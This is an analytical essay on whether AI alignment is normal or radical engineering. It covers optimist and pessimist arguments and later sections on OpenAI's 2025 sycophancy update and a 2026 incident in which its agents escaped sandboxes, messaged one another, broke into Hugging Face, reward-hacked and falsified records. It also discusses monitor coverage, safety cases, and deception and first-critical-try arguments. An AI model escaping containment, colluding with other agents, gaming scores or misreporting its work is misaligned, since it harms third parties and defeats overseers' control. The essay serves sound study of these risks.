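Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent, replied to Yudkowsky in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that advances in AI capability usually work with existing alignment methods. For example, developers could apply RLHF to a network designed by automated search. If they replaced the usual training procedure with one that a computer had learned, they might have to retune it for RLHF, but he called such difficulties "ordinary engineering challenges". He didn't expect a new advance to make all existing alignment methods useless.

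In Vincenti's terms, Pope was predicting that the arrangement of training would stay the same as its parts changed, much as the airliner's general shape survived fifty years of new engines and materials. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, but they still combine it with pretraining and feedback, which fits his forecast. But agreement on an arrangement doesn't prove that it is safe, since shipbuilders and railway companies agreed for decades on how to build boilers that sometimes exploded.

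Pope also rejected one of the main arguments for expecting AI to have strange goals. Yudkowsky compares training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Pope replied that evolution shaped only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and left each person to learn from their surroundings, whereas developers adjust the trained network directly and can penalise behaviour they don't want. He added that a language model has read a great deal about human values, while early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward. Soares answered that a model can predict what people consider right without pursuing it. Pope's objections weaken the analogy, but they don't show what goals a model pursues.

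Pope thought that intuitions from rocketry and computer security were also poor guides. A security measure that stops 99 per cent of attacks soon fails because attackers adapt to it. Pope called a training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time very close to a full solution, because no attacker is adapting to it. How close depends on how often developers use the method and how much harm a single failure can do. If they use it to train 100 systems and the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 have good values is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Pope accepted that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he wanted methods that avoid creating one.

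He concluded that machine learning is its own kind of field and that people should be sceptical of intuitions from any other. This is also a problem for his side, because designers who can borrow little from other fields are closer to radical design. His best answer would be that they can draw on experience within machine learning. He gives one example in which that experience contradicted a pessimist. Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, couldn't have worked on the first try, but according to their inventor they worked within a day.

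The calmer view is most often called "normal technology", a phrase from *AI as Normal Technology* by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They use it as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They count even electricity and the internet as normal, and reject the picture of AI as a separate species. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) presented the dispute over this view as the fundamental question about AI in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

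In the essay, "normal" mainly concerns how a technology spreads and whether people and institutions stay in control of it, while Vincenti's "normal" concerns what designers can take for granted. The turbojet was a radical design, yet airlines and regulators absorbed it in the ordinary way. So AI could be a normal technology even if aligning it were radical design. The essay is therefore better evidence about how much alignment matters than about whether it is normal or radical design.

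Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment matters less than alignment researchers suppose. They distinguish intelligence from control over the world. According to a reading group's summary, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they want to shift attention from aligning models to system safety, which uses established engineering methods to prevent accidents and misuse. Another summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists methods including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs for its task) and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification).

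Like the Therac-20's protective hardware, these methods let engineers use a part they don't fully understand, provided the part can't disable the protection around it. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes that control without alignment is enough. The group also rejects the essay's doubts about superintelligence. The two disputes are connected because a circuit breaker that holds against a careless program may not hold against a system that is better than its designers at finding weaknesses. In the 2026 critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens likewise calls technical progress on alignment urgent, and suspects that people like the original essay because they want it to be true.

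Peter McCluskey responded to the alchemy comparison in *IABIED* (2025), a post on his blog Bayesian Investor titled with the initials of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks alignment looks less like alchemy, which failed consistently, than like training an army not to stage a coup. Tests give moderately promising evidence that the soldiers will usually obey civilian leaders, and there is no great mystery about why some might not. The hard part is checking that the training will hold in situations unlike those the soldiers trained in.

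McCluskey also doubts that the missing theory is worth waiting for. The economist Robin Hanson once asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in twenty years. They said 5 to 10 per cent, which implied that human-level AI was at least another century away. By then, researchers at a different conference were working on the neural networks that would bypass their approach. McCluskey suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are measuring progress along a similarly irrelevant path. He is about 75 per cent confident that people already have the ideas needed to reach moderately superhuman AI safely.

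McCluskey's example of an army is not a clear case of normal design, though. States have long experience with armies, and coups still happen. Officers and soldiers are also both human, so officers can guess at their soldiers' motives in a way that developers can't with a neural network. One reader objected that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because keeping intelligent agents obedient is the alignment problem. McCluskey himself thinks building superintelligence without help from almost-superhuman AI would be unacceptably risky, and says AI companies are reckless enough to make one doubt their sanity.

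### Do developers design a model or grow it?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as "Grown, Not Crafted". Their *Resources for Chapter 2* says that AIs run on computers but violate many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. One could go further and object that Vincenti's distinction between normal and radical design doesn't apply to AIs. Whittle decided how much to twist his turbine blades. An AI developer chooses the network's structure, the data and the scoring, but not the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Before training starts, there is no drawing of the model for engineers to check, as there is for a bridge before it is built.

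But engineers often design a process and let it produce the object, as Kooi did when he patterned a coating and let the oxide grow. A training method is a device too, with an operational principle, a usual arrangement and known faults, so its design can be normal or radical.

The objection does show that the question needs separate answers for the method and for its product. Kooi could see on the slice where the oxide had grown and where it had cracked. Developers can observe what a model does, but they can inspect only some of what it has learned. They can also run a familiar method at a larger scale and get abilities that nobody specified. A bridge designer who enlarges a familiar design risks a similar surprise, but can at least calculate the loads.

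The checklist therefore works fairly well for the method and less well for the trained model. Asking whether the designers can explain how the parts work together assumes that somebody arranged the parts for a purpose. Nobody arranged the parts of a trained model that way, so researchers have to look for the arrangement afterwards, more like biologists than engineers.

### Where the two sides disagree

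Much of the dispute is about levels of design on which the two sides could agree. Soares doesn't deny that feedback changes how a model behaves, and Pope doesn't claim that anyone can read a model's goals from its weights. Few people would object to auditing and monitoring the finished product and limiting access to it. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes models from the products that companies build with them and stresses how large the gap is between the two.

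They disagree about the goals the model learns, a level of the design between the training method and the product. Pope expects training to set these goals well enough, since developers can reward the behaviour they want. McCluskey thinks the means of setting them are mostly known but hard to verify. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to set them, and that everything else depends on them. Narayanan and Kapoor think they matter less, because a well-designed product can contain a model whose goals are uncertain, much as a standard engine let the Dutch car team experiment with the body.

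The two sides differ on whether developers can settle this level of the design and on how much the rest depends on it. Someone who agreed with Soares on the first point and with Narayanan and Kapoor on the second would regard present models as radical parts inside manageable products. In his 2025 review for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question that neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor their critics have settled.

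Soares and McCluskey would still accept some of the same evidence. Soares wants researchers to foresee a model's failures, and McCluskey wants to know whether training holds in unfamiliar situations. Several teams could write down how they expect a new model to behave in conditions unlike its training, then test it in those conditions. If their predictions were usually right, alignment would look more like normal design for models whose behaviour people can still judge. Frequent surprises would count against Pope's view, even if every company kept using the same training steps.

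## What have AI developers learned from their systems' failures?

AI models have already surprised their developers, and in two cases the company has published enough to show what it found and which of its rules it changed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. (An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code.) Both failures led to new rules within months, whereas Americans waited decades for an effective boiler law. But the rules are mostly OpenAI's own, and an agent got past OpenAI's controls again about ten weeks after the break-in.

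### The update that flattered people

An updated version of GPT-4o praised people too readily, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's engineers make such an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them into one model.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

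For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have 20 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither signal has changed.

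OpenAI's tests before the release gave no clear warning. The model did well on fixed question sets on mathematics, coding and conversation, and the safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. This result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the A/B test measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

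Some of the experts who try out OpenAI's models by hand said that an update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no measurement to set against its good results. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. The company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Its testers were in much the same position as the technician who thought General Electric's compressors didn't look right, or as test pilots before the NACA found ways to measure what they felt.

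OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Few engineers can withdraw a faulty product so fast. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, so even a few days of direct trial could affect a great many people. The software developer Simon Willison had criticised that account as thin, but he was happier with the longer one, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

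OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. The new tests cover a fault that had already appeared, while blocking launches on testers' impressions could catch faults that nobody has learned to measure. But outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is keeping its promise, because the promise doesn't specify how strong an impression must be to block a launch.

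### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without open access to the internet.

The agents found ways to reach the internet and to send one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data there, then turned back to OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one group of computers.

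OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had missed earlier warnings. Agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 4 July heavy use by the agents brought down a shared service. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, incidentally deleting the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing. The people leading the repair didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board.

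The Comet went back into service in a similar way, after de Havilland modified it without knowing why the first one had broken up. But nobody at de Havilland had seen the cracks in the lost airplane, while some people at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages and had not gotten the information to those who needed it.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

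### Two inquiries

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

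The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which left out the training in May and the later intrusion into its own systems. It also excluded its remedies from their inquiry and kept the right to redact confidential information. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

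Many of the agents' written reasoning steps survived, and investigators of bridge and airplane failures have never had evidence quite like that. But in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the AI investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of what they appeared to have done. There was also far too much to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

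OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour behind the incident. One was reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Attempts at this had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and the training had rewarded them. Another was persistence. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

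The other two patterns involved groups of agents. OpenAI thought that agents had learned to communicate in training that allowed them to work together, and had then communicated in settings where it had not allowed this. Agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent noted in its reasoning that the task did not cover attacking a real company and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some other agents refused to take part.

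The two inquiries emphasize different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said looking for solutions online was a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked. Most agents had already got the required answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. The reason for the attack affects the choice of remedy, because cutting off the internet stops agents from looking up answers but may not stop them from trying to fool a scorer.

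OpenAI also found that it had run these tests without protections it already had. The versions of its models that customers use run with extra instructions and controls, which in later tests reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. It also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used them in the earlier tests.

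### From findings to rules

The table matches the main findings with changes that OpenAI made or proposed between August and November 2026.

| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed or proposed |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating | Score how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded |
| Agents kept trying impossible tasks | Reward agents for asking for clarification or stopping safely |
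| Agents followed one another's instructions | Train them to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Monitors did not cover the tests | Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Warnings did not reach the right people | Define when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run |
| Agents reached the internet | Train the most advanced models without live internet access |
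| Agents falsified some of their records | Store transcripts where nobody can alter them |

In its strictest rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Doubt is therefore enough to stop the work, whereas on the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers effectively had to prove that the cold was dangerous. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

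OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It was responding both to the break-in and to its conclusion in early August that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. The company told reporters it was tightening its standards more widely, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

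### Did the changes work?

OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident through its new monitoring system, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test was useful, as bursting a Comet cabin in a tank was. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the replay mainly shows that they would catch the same behaviour if it happened again.

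Better evidence came in September, when containment failed again. An agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet, but this time the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This Chinese news report dates the incident to 20 September. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, but the later date fits an 11-day halt better, since training resumed on 1 October. Singh also reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of many incidents.

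Outsiders also examined the monitoring system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that began on 21 July, in which METR and Redwood each sent one person to study OpenAI's code and interview its staff. The two evaluators found several weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this and had agreed to publish only a summary.

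This arrangement is fairly close to the sparring partner that Pugsley proposed, since the evaluators could see much of what the designers saw. But they lacked the standing he wanted, because they could advise OpenAI but not require changes.

### Safety cases

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

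A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For example, a developer might claim that if an agent escapes during training, staff will stop it before it does serious harm. For that to be true, monitors must cover the run and detect the escape, somebody must respond quickly, and the agent must then stop. The September incident is some evidence for detection and quick response. For stopping the agent, OpenAI has built a control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds. The control works in the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own way to shut down.

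On the first requirement, the outside evaluators estimated that OpenAI was monitoring between 75 and 94 per cent of its internal agents' activity on models at or above the level of GPT-5.5, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, a Russian news report. If the monitors detected 95 per cent of the violations in the activity they covered, they would catch about 89 per cent of all violations at the higher estimate (0.94 × 0.95) and about 71 per cent at the lower. Both figures would fall if agents looked for unmonitored places to work. OpenAI was already extending its monitoring during the exercise, so coverage has probably improved since.

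The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In one of them, OpenAI recommends that the automatic graders that score models during training should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn to leave the evidence out.

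It is harder to make a safety case for a training run than for an airplane, because the model changes during the run. OpenAI accepted that it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, or from employee use to public release. But such a review can cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

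### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

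OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block launches over deception, and in this case it did, which is the clearest sign that a lesson from GPT-4o had lasted. But this decision was easier than the one in 2025, because tests had measured the problem and OpenAI already had a new model to sell, the predecessor being less than a month old. A harder case would be a model that scores well on every test and that customers like, but that a few testers find slightly off.

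In 2025, training rewarded answers that users liked, which led to flattery. In 2026, it rewarded agents that found ways to cheat. In both cases the score was a poor measure of what the developers wanted, but a test for sycophancy would not have caught an agent breaking into a server.

### One company's rules or everyone's?

Other developers can't assume that these failures are unique to OpenAI. After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) notes that OpenAI's account doesn't settle which standards the whole industry should adopt.

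ASME's boiler code worked partly because it gave competing manufacturers the same limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for advanced AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements in the United States.

Such rules would have to apply early in development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its procedures for complying with Californian and European law. These procedures apply to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

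## Does experience with weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones?

OpenAI wrote its new rules after studying failures in models that it could still stop and retrain. Alignment researchers use the term "iterative design loop" for this cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Few of them doubt that developers learn something about alignment this way, but they disagree about how much of it will apply to a system whose failure could be irreversible.

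### The first critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One of the main reasons was that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can learn a lot from weak systems because they survive the mistakes. But at some level of capability a badly aligned AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the error. Developers therefore have to align the dangerous system with methods they have tried only on safer ones. Yudkowsky thought people could solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

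He also expected new problems to appear along with new abilities. An AI has no real option of replacing its programmers until it is capable enough to succeed, so developers may never see a weak system face that choice. Another expected problem is an AI that behaves well only to deceive its overseers. If we don't know when deception will appear, a reasonable guess is that about half of the problems will first appear after it does, when developers can no longer trust what they see. No data support this guess, and deception could appear very early or very late.

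Researchers can try to produce, in the laboratory, problems that would otherwise appear only in stronger systems. Yudkowsky accepted that this would help, but only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the real system.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, separated this worry from some weaker ones. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. People sometimes get difficult technical projects, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practising in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one. So having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely, and the worry about AI depends on the further claim that no safe setting is similar enough.

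Carlsmith located the first critical try at the point where AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. He distinguished four ways in which this could come about:

- One AI could do it alone.
- Several AIs could do it by coordinating.
- Several AIs could do it by seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating.
- Several AIs could do it by seeking power separately over a long period.

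He thought people should work to make sure that no single AI ever has this ability. The second case is harder to avoid, because people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others, and those AIs might cooperate with each other. Cutting off communication between AIs would help in the second case but not in the third. In the fourth, people have more time to notice and respond.

The distinction also affects what developers can learn from tests. Testing one agent at a time teaches developers little about what hundreds will do together, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 when its agents found a way to exchange messages. Developers may also not know that a critical try is under way, and even if they pass it, they may face another with a stronger system.

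### The case for learning from each system

Paul Christiano (2022), an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers have to get the first critical try right. But he thought Yudkowsky often moved from this to the different claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can build small models of the feared failures and measure how far they are from being able to read what a network has learned.

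Christiano also questioned whether developers will ever need to make one large leap from a weak system to an enormously stronger one. They keep training as capability gradually increases, so a method has to carry over only from each system to the next. He expected systems that could greatly speed up alignment research to arrive before systems that could overpower people. He thought researchers could study deception in advance. Solving it would let them see and work on the remaining problems, which hardly matter if deception goes unsolved.

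Still, he thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time. In his view, this made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists. He also expected AI to go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within perhaps a few years. Developers have less chance to learn from a series of small steps if they take them quickly.

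OpenAI adopted a similar view as company policy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says that the company once expected AI to change suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world. It therefore thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak models with exaggerated caution, and at first withheld its early model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and releases each one partly to learn how to make the next one safe.

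Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof. A company can believe that releases are informative and still require evidence of safety before each one. OpenAI warned that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

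As evidence that experience carries over, Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them. They also doubt that there will be a sharp line between an AI too weak to resist control and one strong enough to kill everyone. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They argue that AIs will also pass through such a stage, during which people will be able to correct them.

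This record is good evidence that alignment methods carry over between systems whose work people can mostly check. It does little to settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky also expects patches to work on such systems. Some methods carried over from one model to the next, but developers had to replace others.

### Five ways the loop can fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed with the optimists that people will probably survive if they can see the problems and fix them. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on the cases where they can't, and described five such cases.

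The first is a sudden gain in capability, which makes developers skip the systems whose failures would have been both informative and survivable. The first system after the jump then has to be right. Fermi's group could measure the pile after each layer. If they had gone from layer 33 to layer 60 in one step, they would have had no readings from the layers where the danger was closest.

The second is deception. Suppose an AI pursues a goal of its own but behaves well whenever it might be caught. It would pass a test of good behaviour every time, just as a well-aligned AI would, so repeating the test would not help developers tell which one they had.

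Wentworth thought the third way, in which developers hide problems from themselves, was more basic because it can happen without a clever AI. He imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon write software that fails without showing a message. RLHF works in much the same way, because it rewards a model for answers that look good to a reviewer. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers notice 80. Training removes 60 of those and hides the other 20. The model now makes 40 kinds of mistake instead of 100, but reviewers can't correct them because they don't notice any.

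For this reason Wentworth called RLHF uniquely terrible among alignment methods. He goes too far if he means that the hidden problems stay hidden. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, but users noticed it within days. He considered a similar objection, that humanity has survived even though organisations constantly reward people for hiding problems. He answered that people usually find out about the problems after a disaster, and that twentieth-century disasters were rarely large enough to threaten humanity.

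Fourth, developers may not know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator to run in a garage. It works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing how well it generated power would never have raised the question. Leaded gasoline is a real case. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test of the engine could not reveal the harm to people, which took decades to appear.

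An AI adviser might raise a question that people had missed, but they would still have to judge its answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and experimenting with the powder is dangerous.

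The fifth failure comes from an argument by Christiano that Wentworth quotes. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep whichever works, but this method can't be used to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no simple measurement shows whether he reached the right conclusion. Trial and error improves what people can measure but may not improve what they want. For example, it may lower reported crime without lowering actual crime. Wentworth thought this was the main reason to doubt the loop for alignment, because in other fields people usually know what they want.

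However, engineers have sometimes had to find out, as airplane builders did with handling. But pilots could feel whether an airplane handled well, whereas Bob may never clearly experience being wrong.

Only the first two failures depend much on how capable the AI is. Developers can study the other three in present systems.

### Learning something and learning enough

In 2026 Yudkowsky complained that critics had misunderstood him for years. He said he meant that what people learn from earlier AIs won't be enough to solve alignment, not that they should learn nothing from them or that mathematics alone could solve it. One reader compared the misunderstanding to asking a painter whether she will sell enough pictures to pay the rent, and being told that selling pictures brings in money.

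He illustrated the point with lost spacecraft and with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. The French had learned from the First World War and gave the forts underground railways and air conditioning. They defended the Ardennes forest more lightly because they expected an army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to send troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell.

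Yudkowsky uses the example to answer two common replies. One is that people will have many chances to learn, since there will be many AIs and many small failures. The French also fought many battles and could lose one without losing the war, but the war as a whole was a critical try. The other reply is that AI will develop gradually. The German army also arrived gradually, one unit after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between the first unit and the next. Gradual change helps only people who can learn from it and make corrections quickly enough.

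The example is weaker as a case of unforeseeable surprise, because French war games had suggested that the Germans might come through the Ardennes, and commanders discounted the results. Other readers pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and won. Having only one try tells us little about the odds of success without some idea of how hard the task is. An AI trying to seize power might also fail the first time, and Carlsmith counts catching one in the act among the things people could learn from.

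Yudkowsky explains the difficulty partly by pointing out that lending someone ten dollars won't tell you whether to trust them with a billion. Someone who would steal the billion may still repay the ten, because ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that could reason about its situation might have good reason to behave well while it was weak and none once it was strong. If so, developers could keep improving their tests of weak systems without ever learning how a strong one would act.

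The alignment researcher Sam Marks suggested a way around this. AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and correct the training. Something like this happened in July 2026, when investigators caught OpenAI's agents falsifying parts of their own records. But investigators can count only the attempts they catch, so a lower count next year could mean either that the agents have become more honest or that they have become better at hiding their deception.

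Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that people can learn before the critical try, and that the last safe system will still differ somewhat from the first dangerous one. Neither has measured this difference. Yudkowsky says it will be far larger than the one between NASA's test chambers and space, where even good engineers with well-tested physics lost spacecraft. Christiano expects many small differences instead of one large one.

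### Harms's attempt to imagine success

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025), alignment researcher Max Harms tried to picture in detail how developers might use iterative design to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it helps people correct it and shut it down. He thought the attempt would probably fail, but he wanted to know whether anyone could be sure of that, as Wentworth was.

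His imaginary AI, Yunna, is roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people thinking fast and working together. People decide how many copies run, can read its written reasoning, and test it with traps. Its training rewards it for shutting down when told to and for reporting other copies that suggest scheming. One wise and careful person is in charge. Yunna is still slightly misaligned at the start because the examples it learned from contain mistakes.

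Harms went through Wentworth's five failures and grouped them into three threats. He put the chance that a jump in capability would ruin the project at 25 per cent, deception and hidden problems at 50 per cent, and confusion about what people want at 70 per cent. The chance of escaping all three is then

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent. He described this as thinking aloud. The multiplication assumes that the threats are independent, and the answer changes a good deal without that assumption. If the same circumstances tended to produce all three, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent, and if each threat tended to strike when the others didn't, it could be zero. He had also assumed away politics and competition between companies, so 11 per cent is not an estimate for the world as it is.

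The largest of his three numbers is for confusion about goals, which careful monitoring reduces least. Harms hoped that corrigibility is simpler to specify than human values as a whole. He also suggested having other programs paraphrase the AI's philosophical arguments to remove manipulation, then giving the paraphrases to a sceptical group of philosophers and researchers.

Wentworth objected to an earlier step, Harms's expectation that an AI trained to be corrigible would search its own thinking for signs of scheming. He argued that training can reward an AI only for producing text that sounds like the result of such a search, which may be easier than actually searching. People and current AI models both make up explanations of how they reached an answer.

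Harms responded by comparing the AI to a student learning algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, but can set harder problems, leave the room, check for hidden devices and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. An AI that knows about the tests is harder to examine, but Harms thought developers could still gather evidence by making it believe nobody was watching. In addition, seizing power is a behaviour, so training an AI to behave well in a laboratory should make it less likely to seize power in that laboratory.

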